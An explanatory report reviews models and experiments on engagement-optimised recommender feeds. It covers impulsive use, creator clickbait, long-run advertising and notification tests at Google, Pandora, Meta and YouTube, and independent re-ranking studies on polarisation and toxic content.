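The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those the user could not resist. A user who expects the net value to be negative stays away. The table uses invented numbers, with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| | Moreishness p | Span q | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
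| Original feed | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds produce visits of the same length, so session length alone cannot show that one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth 10. If a platform kept increasing moreishness, engagement would double, and then the user would quit when moreishness rose just past 0.83.

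Moreishness is not always bad. If more tempting items are also somewhat better, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, the net value peaks at 6 when p is 0.5, compared with 5 when p is zero. But a platform that maximises engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where the net value is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed differs from the best one for users, there are only two possible reasons. It may be more moreish. Or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If neither can happen to any great extent, maximising engagement does little damage. Let a be the highest possible moreishness, let every feed's value per item lie within b of v₀, and let T be the length of a visit to the best feed. The loss to the user is then at most:

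2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a and b both 0.05, v₀ = 2 and T = 10, the loss is at most about 1.1, while the best feed is worth about 10. Nearly all of the 1.1 comes from the differences in value, which add up over a visit.

These results assume that users can foresee what a visit will be like. The worst outcome in the table is zero because such users would stay away from a feed that made them worse off. Users who underestimate their own impulsiveness would keep returning to it, and the platform would never see them quit. The model also leaves out habit, since what a user reads today doesn't affect their tastes tomorrow. How moreish real feeds are is an empirical question that field data on regret and satisfaction can help answer.

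A platform can test for the problem with fairly little effort. Among the longest visits, satisfaction reported in surveys should rise with visit length if span is greater than moreishness, and fall if moreishness is greater. If many users leave when the app suggests a break, they were probably using it on impulse. A change that lengthens visits but reduces the number of visitors is another warning sign. Offering more videos to choose from can also mislead a platform, because each extra thumbnail is another chance to trigger an impulse. Engagement tests will tend to favour too many choices, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct an exception.

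Because the platform in the model does not seek profit, the model shows that even a well-meaning firm could end up with a harmful engagement objective. A firm that has run such tests and seen the results no longer has this excuse.

### When creators respond to the metric

The models so far treat the supply of content as given. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) considers this a reasonable simplification for Netflix or Amazon, but not for TikTok or YouTube, where creators change what they make to suit the ranking. Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most recommenders in practice still optimise each user's recommendations separately, and that this significantly harms users in the long run.

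*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators respond when a platform recommends content by engagement. Two or more creators compete to be recommended. Each chooses how much to invest in quality, which users like, and in gaming (tricks such as clickbait or outrage), which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but gaming does so with less investment. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept, and users reject any item worth less to them than leaving.

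Because of that last condition, gaming and quality rise together. A creator who adds outrage must also add quality, or readers will leave. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may attract them directly.

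When users are all equally tolerant of tricks, making the metric harder to game lowers the average quality of what they read. Suppose being recommended is worth one unit of effort to a creator, a unit of quality takes one unit of effort, and each unit of outrage needs a unit of quality to keep the reader. If outrage takes no effort, a creator can put the whole unit of effort into quality and add an equal amount of outrage. If outrage takes half as much effort as quality, the same effort produces only two-thirds of a unit of each. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, as Twitter did, because creators would then waste less effort on working them out.

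That advice depends on users being able to judge an item before they consume it. Clickbait works by preventing this. If readers discover the trick only after clicking, a creator doesn't need to make up for it with quality, and there may just be more gaming when gaming becomes easier. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users cannot always judge items in advance.

They also compare engagement ranking with ranking by quality alone and with choosing at random from the items a user would accept. The results depend largely on whether users differ in how much gaming they tolerate.

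| Outcome of engagement ranking | Users equally tolerant | Users differ in tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality consumed, compared with quality ranking | Lower, unless gaming is free | Can be far lower even if gaming is free |
| Engagement, compared with quality ranking | At least as high | Can be lower |
| Users' welfare, compared with random choice | Lower if a plain item has positive value, otherwise equal | Can be higher or lower |

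Random choice can leave readers better off than engagement ranking even though it gives creators no reason to make an effort. Suppose that an item made with no effort is worth 1 to a reader. Under random choice, creators make no effort because it would not help them, and the reader gets 1. Under engagement ranking with free tricks, creators add tricks until the reader is about to leave, and the reader gets nothing. If effortless items had no value, the reader would get nothing under random choice either.

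When users differ widely in tolerance, each creator targets one narrow group, has less to gain, and invests less in quality. Engagement can then end up lower than if the platform had ranked by quality. This result matters most for the commercial argument because it would give a firm paid by advertisers a selfish reason to change its objective, which supports the view that care in choosing objectives is profitable in the long run. But the firm could measure quality only roughly, through surveys and similar feedback. An ordinary A/B test would also probably miss the gain in engagement, because creators respond to the ranking that most of their audience sees.

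### Choosing the weights

A platform that cannot rank by quality directly still has to put weights on the behaviours in its ranking formula. Milli and colleagues compare behaviours in three respects: how well they indicate that the user values the item, how noisy the predictions of them are, and how hard they are for producers to manipulate. In their model two producers compete for one user, whose interest is in seeing the better item first. The best weight for the user on behaviour j is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its predictions:

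w_j ∝ VF_j / Σ_jj

A behaviour that is half as faithful as another but has a quarter of the variance should get twice the weight. A firm therefore has a legitimate reason to favour plentiful signals like clicks over scarce ones like survey answers, but only up to a limit it can calculate.

Resistance to manipulation does not appear in the formula because manipulation is equally hard for both producers and they put the same effort into it. Their efforts cancel out, and the better item ranks first as often as it would without manipulation. Because this effort is wasted, the producers would prefer more weight on behaviours that are hard to manipulate. Users are unaffected only because manipulation in this model does not change an item's value. In the clickbait model it lowers that value, so it does affect users. The result would also fail if effort improved the items, as Milli and colleagues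 point out, or if manipulation were easier for one producer than the other.

They tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. Using links from 2017, they calculated weights for six reactions from one month's data, then used those weights to rank the next month's links. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and scored the other reactions by their correlation with it. The formula's weights produced more value than weights based on faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five thumbs-up. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the formula was not designed to improve either.

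The test re-ranked old data, so no user saw the new order and no publisher could adapt to it. Treating "Love" as a measure of value is also generous. Still, the test suggests that a platform can use data it already has to improve at least some weights for users.

Recorded engagement can also rise without any change in what people value. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a group of users agrees to give high ratings to items they would otherwise rate zero, to change what the system recommends. A platform whose payoff is total engagement gains from the false ratings, so it has little reason to correct them unless advertisers or other users discount the inflated figures.

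### Adding rival platforms

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that engagement ranking may fail to keep users when platforms compete, but they do not model a rival. The model of impulsive users can be extended to show what a rival might do by including the value of a better feed in W, the value of the user's time elsewhere. If W rises from 1 to 1.5 in the earlier example, the number of unwanted items that users will tolerate on each visit falls from 5 to about 1.7. But if the rival also maximises engagement, it too will leave users no better off than they would be without either platform, so W will stay at 1 and neither platform will face pressure to change.

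In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) simulated users playing a game with their neighbours in a network, where each user can cooperate or cheat. A recommender suggests new neighbours, and its engagement is measured by how often users switch. Users want to switch only when a neighbour cheats, so a recommender that always suggested cheats produced the most switching. Competition between recommenders generally left this toy society better off than either engagement maximisers or no recommender at all. The outcome depends on the rules of an artificial game, so it is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be between real platforms.

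*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, less encouraging model, in which each user has a software agent that compares recommendations from several platforms. The platforms compete through how they describe their items, not by choosing different objectives, and they can exaggerate. Access to more platforms need not make users better off, because the agent can check a description only against items the user has consumed. Zheng and colleagues find conditions on the platforms' resources and honesty under which users gain on average. Outside those conditions, users are in much the same position as Shavell's diners, who cannot tell which kitchen is clean.

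## Companies' own experiments: what a better objective costs

Large platforms run randomised experiments all the time, so they can measure what they lose by adopting a more careful objective. The result depends heavily on how long the experiment lasts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that teams usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. They also compare users who have the new features with a holdout group who do not, over six to twelve months. A change can look bad in the launch test and good against the holdout, or the other way round.

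### Why a short test favours the short run

Two weeks is enough to count the clicks that an extra advert brings in, but not to see whether people gradually stop looking at adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured that slower response among users of Google's search engine. They use the term "ads blindness" for a falling inclination to click on adverts and "ads sightedness" for a rising one. They tracked ten changes to the number of adverts and the way Google ranked them. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

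change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−rt))

The rate r was about the same in all ten cases. Suppose half of the final change happens within 30 days (an invented figure). Over a two-week test, users would show on average only about 15 per cent of that change, while the clicks on the extra adverts would appear in full from the first day.

Running the test for longer does not solve the problem by itself. The direct effect of extra adverts varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and these swings can hide the slow change in behaviour. Hohnhold and colleagues found it almost impossible to adjust for the swings statistically, so they changed the design. They showed one random group of browsers the new version for months while another group saw the old one, and then gave both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had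 learned. To track the learning over time, they also drew a fresh group each day from browsers that normally saw the old version, and showed it the new one for that day only. This group saw the same page as the long-term group but had not grown used to it.

Each study took about three months, so Google could not run one for every change. Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts the long-run response from things a short test can measure, mainly the quality of the adverts. Google then used these predictions in the metric by which it judges ordinary experiments. This improves the objective with little extra testing, since a few long studies correct many short ones. But the model is based on few data points, and the effects of changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict.

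### Showing fewer adverts

Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing its auction for search adverts to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The abstract of their paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, more cautiously suggests that fewer adverts on the internet at large could have a neutral or even positive effect on business in the long run.

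*Focus on the Long-term* (glinden, 2022), a blog post about the research, explains that showing fewer adverts can pay because a site that shows more has to use weaker ones, and people respond by looking at adverts less. In an invented example, a page earns 10 clicks per hundred searches, and a weak extra advert adds one more, so a short test shows a gain of 10 per cent. If users then become 12 per cent less willing to click on any advert, the page ends up with 9.7 clicks, fewer than the original 10.

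Pandora, an internet radio service, ran a much longer experiment, whose results give less support to restraint. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora normally interrupted the music four times an hour, alternating between one advert and two. The experiment tested three, four or six interruptions an hour, each with one advert, two, or an alternation of the two. Pandora assigned 1 per cent of listeners to each of the nine combinations and another 10 per cent to a control group, and kept them in the same group for 21 months.

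The table compares the extreme groups with the control group. The last column is the product of the first two results, a rough index of how many adverts Pandora played.

| Group | Adverts heard per hour | Hours listened in the final month (control = 100) | Total adverts played (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest adverts | 2.74 | 101.8 | 77 |
| Control | 3.63 | 100 | 100 |
| Most adverts | 5.02 | 97.1 | 134 |

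Each extra advert per hour on Pandora cut listening by about 2 per cent. The loss built up slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A 1 per cent increase in adverts reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent at first and 0.07 per cent by the end. A test of a month or two could therefore have understated the loss by a factor of three. More than four-fifths of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or not at all, so a team that measured only how long people listened on the days they used Pandora would have missed most of it.

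Even three times as large, the loss was still small. Listeners in the group with the most adverts spent less time on Pandora but still heard about a third more adverts in total. If advertisers had paid the same for each one, Pandora would have earned more from advertising even after 21 months. Cutting the number of adverts per hour by 1 per cent would increase the total played only if listening rose by more than 1 per cent, and it rose by about 0.07 per cent. Pandora already left some slots empty, so it might not have been able to sell that many extra adverts at the same price if it had played them to its whole audience. Goli and colleagues could not use the company's revenue data to settle the question, because their agreement with Pandora ruled out a full cost-benefit analysis.

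Extra adverts also led some listeners to subscribe to the advert-free version, which cost $4.99 a month. One more advert per hour raised the share of listeners subscribing at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points, worth about 0.75 cents a month per listener. It also raised the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so Goli and colleagues think more adverts for everyone might be too costly. Still, a firm that sells a paid version has a reason to make the free one less pleasant, unlike a firm funded only by adverts.

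Even a six-month holdout can be too short to measure the full effect of adverts. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* covers a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore capture nearly all the new subscriptions that extra adverts bring but only part of the lost listening. Goli and colleagues add that varying the number of adverts by listener could increase subscription profits without reducing overall advertising profits, though it might leave listeners worse off. Long-run measurement can help a firm identify users who will tolerate more adverts, as well as help it treat its users better.

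Firms that don't run an experiment can badly misjudge the answer in either direction. When Goli and colleagues used ordinary records from the control group, following the same listeners over time, they overestimated the listening lost to adverts by a factor of about three. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advert. Heavy listeners use up the adverts available to them, so more listening leads to fewer adverts per hour, while fewer adverts per hour also lead to more listening. Managers who trusted those records might have chosen fewer adverts than was in Pandora's long-run interest.

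Other services lie between the two cases. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* uses three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, covering about ten million people. Those who saw intrusive adverts produced up to 6 per cent less traffic, searches and clicks, and the reduction continued over sixty days. In a field experiment on social media, however, Stalinski found that users were much less sensitive to the number of adverts than to monetary prices. Hohnhold and colleagues call the idea that more adverts mean more money misguided in the long run. It seems to be wrong for Google's mobile search pages, but Pandora's figures suggest it can be right elsewhere.

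Even where showing fewer adverts would raise long-run profit, someone has to accept the short-run loss. Goldstein (2014) and his co-authors describe a conflict inside publishing firms between people who want to maximise this period's sales commissions and those who want to keep users for longer. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem, in which a bonus for a measurable task draws effort away from one that is harder to measure.

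### Sending fewer notifications

Notifications pose a similar choice, because each one may bring a user back today but make them more likely to ignore the next. Meta (2022) describes a change to how Instagram chooses which notifications to send. The usual approach was to send those that people were likely to click on. But someone who opens Instagram every morning will often click on a notification when they would have opened the app anyway, so a click is poor evidence that the notification was worth sending. Instagram's engineers instead used a model that estimates how much each notification changes what the user does. The system sent substantially fewer notifications, and Meta saw no decline in engagement.

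Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further change that lowers the scores of repetitive notifications, such as several about the same author. Daily volume fell significantly, and the share of notifications that people clicked on rose. That share is a weak measure of success, because it can rise when a firm drops its least popular messages. If Instagram sends ten notifications and people click on two, the share is 20 per cent. If it sends only the best five and people click on an average of 1.5, the share is 30 per cent, but clicks have fallen by a quarter. The steady engagement in the 2022 test is better evidence that Instagram lost nothing by sending fewer notifications.

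Neither change required Meta to give up anything it valued. Clicks were a poor proxy for what the company itself wanted, and when its engineers found a better proxy, users got fewer interruptions.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

YouTube made a larger correction in 2012, when it stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to count how long people watched. Cristos Goodrow, its engineering director, explained why in a WNYC Studios interview about the "Reply Girls", who had gamed the older system. He said a camera shop can recommend the model most people buy, but it would give better advice if customers reported afterwards how much they liked the camera.

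Daily views fell by about 20 per cent in one day in March 2012, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Some creators lost much of their advertising income, and one told Goodrow that he would have to go back to work. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* put the average viewing time per video at 3.95 minutes, up from 3.39 in January. That 17 per cent rise was too small to offset a 20 per cent fall in views, and Softpedia reported that total time on the site, the new measure, also fell at first.

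Later results were better. When YouTube extended the change to its search results, it summed up the experiments as "less clicking, more watching". Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's later account that clicks dropped in the short term but more users kept coming back in the long term.

These figures support the view that a firm can profit by accepting a short-run loss, but watch time was also a growth target. YouTube said in 2012 that the average household watched several hours of television a day, and that it had "a lot of growing to do". The company replaced a proxy that served its own aim badly with one that served it better. The extra hours were not necessarily good for viewers, because people can watch for a long time on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

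YouTube's managers also came to see that gap. The company began asking viewers what they thought of individual videos, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on a YouTube system that predicts the answers and uses them in ranking. One survey offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", probably because people rarely choose anything below four on an ordinary five-point scale. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was also working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work. The choice of measure mattered because the company used such measures to set pay as well as to build its recommendation system.

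Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube tried to improve quality by lowering the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and risen above the level in the holdout group. A guardrail that blocked any change that reduced watch time by more than, say, 0.3 per cent in a short test could have stopped this change, even though it later increased watch time.

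### Adding quality ratings and surveys to engagement

Cunningham and colleagues collected similar evidence from other platforms. The table shows the main non-engagement signals they discuss.

| Signal | Example | Reported effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score for an item, the same for all viewers | LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice | Often increases long-term retention |
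| Survey about one item | Facebook asks whether a post was worth the user's time | Some prediction models correlate with retention, others do not |
| Survey about the whole service | YouTube asks about problems on today's homepage | Ranking changes often affect the experiences people report, but seldom change overall satisfaction enough to detect |
| User control | Hiding a post or blocking an account | Few people use it, but it helps to identify poor content |

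Retention here means that users choose to come back, which firms measure with counts such as daily or monthly users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. A weak signal can still help when a system adds it to millions of ranking decisions, but the system cannot rely heavily on that signal alone.

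Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. The biggest effect came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", low-quality sites built to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A launch test, or even a one-month test, would have supported removing the quality terms, against the company's own interest.

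Several platforms kept random groups of users on feeds sorted mainly by time instead of engagement. For months or years, those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. Twitter's group saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. The commercial case for a better objective is therefore mostly for adding other signals to engagement rather than dropping it. These experiments measured only viewers, so they missed any effect on what creators chose to make.

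A firm cannot easily calculate which weights in its ranking formula would keep the most users. The formula often has hundreds of terms, and testing the weights properly would take many large, long experiments. Existing records are more plentiful but biased, because people who comment a lot differ from those who don't. Participants in the workshop agreed that actions that take effort or show intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, generally predict retention better than passive ones.

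### Survey models in 2026

Meta has since given surveys a larger role in ranking Reels, its short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that the company asks randomly chosen viewers to answer "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. A model trained on their answers predicts how other viewers would respond. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the change led the system to recommend more niche, high-quality videos and increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

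In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) chose their survey measure for its ability to predict whether people come back. The measure predicted next-day return better than engagement or other survey measures did, especially for users with little history on the platform. They then used predicted survey answers to adjust scores in the last stage of a social media platform's ranking system. Engagement, retention and content quality all improved in a 14-day test.

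Since YouTube moved to watch time, engineers have stopped looking for one better behaviour to maximise and now add predicted survey answers to a score that still consists largely of engagement. The time horizon has changed much less. Whether a user returns the next day is a better target than a click, but measuring it could not have revealed Pandora's losses, which took a year to appear, or the reversal in Facebook's two-year holdout.

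Language models might make quality scores cheaper, because human raters now do much of the labelling. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought this might allow wider monitoring, but their discussion was speculative and left open how to do it, including how to keep humans involved in decisions about individual posts. Cheaper labels would remove one excuse for leaving quality out of an objective, but a firm would still have to decide how much engagement to give up for quality.

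### Which results firms publish

Firms have more reason to publish a change that pleased users and made money than one they rejected because it cost too much. The successes at Google, YouTube and Meta therefore show that restraint can be profitable, but not how often. Pandora let researchers publish how its listeners behaved, but not a discussion of what the company should do about it. Reiley (2018) registered the Pandora trial in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising* two years after it had ended, so the registration does not rule out that the outcomes were chosen afterwards.

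Facebook's two-year holdout is less open to this objection, because Cunningham and colleagues took it from leaked documents and a later book. It is also the strongest evidence for the optimistic view, since keeping the quality terms served the firm's long-run interest. But clickbait and pages full of adverts annoy the same people whose activity Facebook counts, whereas the experiment would not detect a post's harm to somebody who never sees it, however long it ran.

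Retention is also an imperfect measure of value to the user, because people return to services out of habit as well as because they find them useful. Goli and colleagues suggest that listening to music is habit-forming, and that habits adjust gradually when the service gets worse. Pandora's low figure for lost listening may therefore mean that people hardly minded the adverts, or that they minded but kept listening out of habit.

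Firms could measure well-being directly, but ranking changes usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, a firm would need roughly 157,000 completed surveys in each group, which only the largest platforms could collect. A firm that runs a smaller test could miss real harm and truthfully report that it found none. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable users.

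## Independent experiments on ranking and users

Researchers outside the platforms have less reason than the companies to hold back an unwelcome result, but they can rarely change a platform's ranking. Many instead ask volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders or hides posts after the platform has sent them. Extensions work on desktop computers, but most people read social media on their phones. Extensions also don't change creators' incentives, because people without the extension still see the usual feed.

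### What users think of the posts chosen for them

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts the ranking had picked for each of 806 American users and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order. The table shows how the engagement-ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

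| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement ranking's posts to chronological ones. If their ratings followed a bell curve, they would rate a random post from the engagement ranking above a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political posts, they would do so only about 45 times in 100.

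The engagement-ranked posts were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD, and left readers with a lower opinion of it. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Yet engagement ranking kept people on Twitter for longer in the company's own experiments, so a ranking can pass a test of time spent while showing readers political posts they would rather not see.

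Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted, using the ten posts each user rated highest out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and partisan hostility, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side, including attacks on the reader's own party. Attacks on the other party stayed about as common. The ratings had only three levels, so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side.

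About half of the candidate posts came from the engagement ranking, so a platform choosing from all its posts might get a different result. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the experiment could not measure whether people would have spent less time on it.

### Turning engagement ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a large group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change over periods of up to three months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) list in *The Prosocial Ranking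 Challenge* three more null results on political attitudes, from experiments on Meta's platforms that cut reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources, and political adverts.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later objected that Meta had changed its ranking during the study. They argued that its temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud had reduced misinformation in the default feed, which served as the comparison. If so, the chronological feed looked worse on untrustworthy content than it would have beside Meta's normal ranking. Random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, but the results describe Facebook's ranking during months when Meta was taking unusual care.

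An experiment on X suggests another reason for caution about the null result on attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 finished. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 82 per cent of those moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The views of those moved to the ranked feed on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 SD.

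Switching the ranking off had no such effect on people's views, and the drop in their engagement (0.06 SD) was too small to distinguish from chance. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the ranking was on. It showed them conservative activists, and some people followed those activists and kept following them after the ranking was off. An experiment that only switches a ranking off can therefore miss an influence the ranking has already had. Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off significantly affected polarisation, party allegiance or well-being.

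Kalra (2025) tested a more drastic change on eight million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, replacing its ranking with randomly chosen posts. Exposure to toxic content fell by 27 per cent, but usage fell by 35 per cent. If exposure means the number of toxic posts seen, it may have fallen because users saw fewer posts of every kind. Random selection removes the ranking's benefits as well as its harms, so the drop in usage is the effect of having no objective at all.

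### Re-ranking for less hostility

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in users' X feeds but otherwise kept X's ranking. According to The Decoder, the experiment included 1,256 American users and took place in the summer before the 2024 election. Users who saw fewer such posts felt less hostile to the opposing party, and users who saw more felt more hostile.

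The usual measure of this hostility is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, each rated on a 100-point scale. Piccardi and colleagues changed this gap by 2.1 points in ten days. In the United States, it has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so the change they produced is equal in size to roughly three years of growth.

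Stray and colleagues tested whether such an effect would last, and what it would cost the platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 users to a control group or to one of five rankers:

- One moved up posts with "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
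- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One replaced them with posts that contradict stereotypes of the two parties.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

Taken together, the rankers narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 points. Their effect on the researchers' broader index of polarisation was small, at 0.027 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

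Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. If the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. The polarisation result is more believable because all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found a change of similar size. Two rankers, the one that added news and the one that combined bridging posts with less outrage, each had a significant effect on their own.

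The extra time on X suggests that its own ranking was not maximising the time users spent there. If it had been, any change by outsiders should have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do more for society without losing business. But X's revenue depends on more than time spent, and one of the five rankers, which favoured posts with appeal to both parties, significantly reduced time on X.

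On average, users reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 SD), mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Lower polarisation largely benefits other people, so a platform that relied on its own users' satisfaction would have been steered away from this improvement. However, the ranker that combined bridging posts with less outrage reduced polarisation without a significant fall in reported experience.

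A newer experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, also found little conflict between reducing toxic content and users' enjoyment. Researchers at Northwestern University compared three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third showed less from the most prolific posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones. The university reports that the third feed reduced exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform (Northwestern University, 2026).

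### What toxic posts are worth to a platform

Changes in time spent are an uncertain guide to revenue. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a measure closer to revenue by counting adverts. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 American users, mostly through adverts on Twitter, and recorded two weeks of normal use. For the next six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments from about half of the users if its model predicted that more than three in ten people would call the text toxic. This removed about 7 per cent of what the platforms sent these users and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73 per cent.

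| Change when the extension hid toxic content | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9.2% | −1.5%, not significant | −6.8% |
| Adverts shown | −27% | −5.7%, weak evidence | Not measured |
| Clicks on adverts | −19% | −20% | Not measured |

The advert counts include the few adverts that the extension hid, so the fall in advert views comes from people scrolling through less of the feed. Facebook's advert views fell by three times the percentage that its users' time did. The small changes in time spent in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could therefore accompany larger percentage changes in revenue.

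Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite 2022 advert prices of $6.72 per thousand views on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter. At those prices, the loss is about $5.60 a year for each desktop user on Facebook and 36 cents on Twitter. To make it up, Facebook would have to charge 37 per cent more per advert, and Twitter about 6 per cent more.

Advertisers might pay extra for a less toxic feed, but there is little evidence of how much. After Musk bought Twitter, many advertisers worried about what their adverts would appear beside, and the average advert price fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, before recovering to $2.23 by 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this to suggest that advertisers may not react very strongly to toxicity, though much else at the company changed in those years.

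The evidence is firmest for Facebook. When the researchers used a stricter method that accounts for the similarity between each person's days, the fall in overall engagement across the three platforms was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Hiding toxic content did not clearly change how often people liked or posted things. It also had no detectable effect on their well-being or on what they would pay to keep the extension for another month, but only about half of the participants answered the final survey, so these two results are weak evidence that there was no effect.

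Changing a feed does not necessarily reduce its use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to the Meta experiment in which showing people fewer like-minded posts left their time on Facebook unchanged. To find out what makes toxic posts engaging, the researchers separately surveyed 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. The researchers also asked participants how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts again. Participants seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests they found it unpleasant. There was no such difference for a post that merely contained swearing, and participants found it more entertaining than a milder version.

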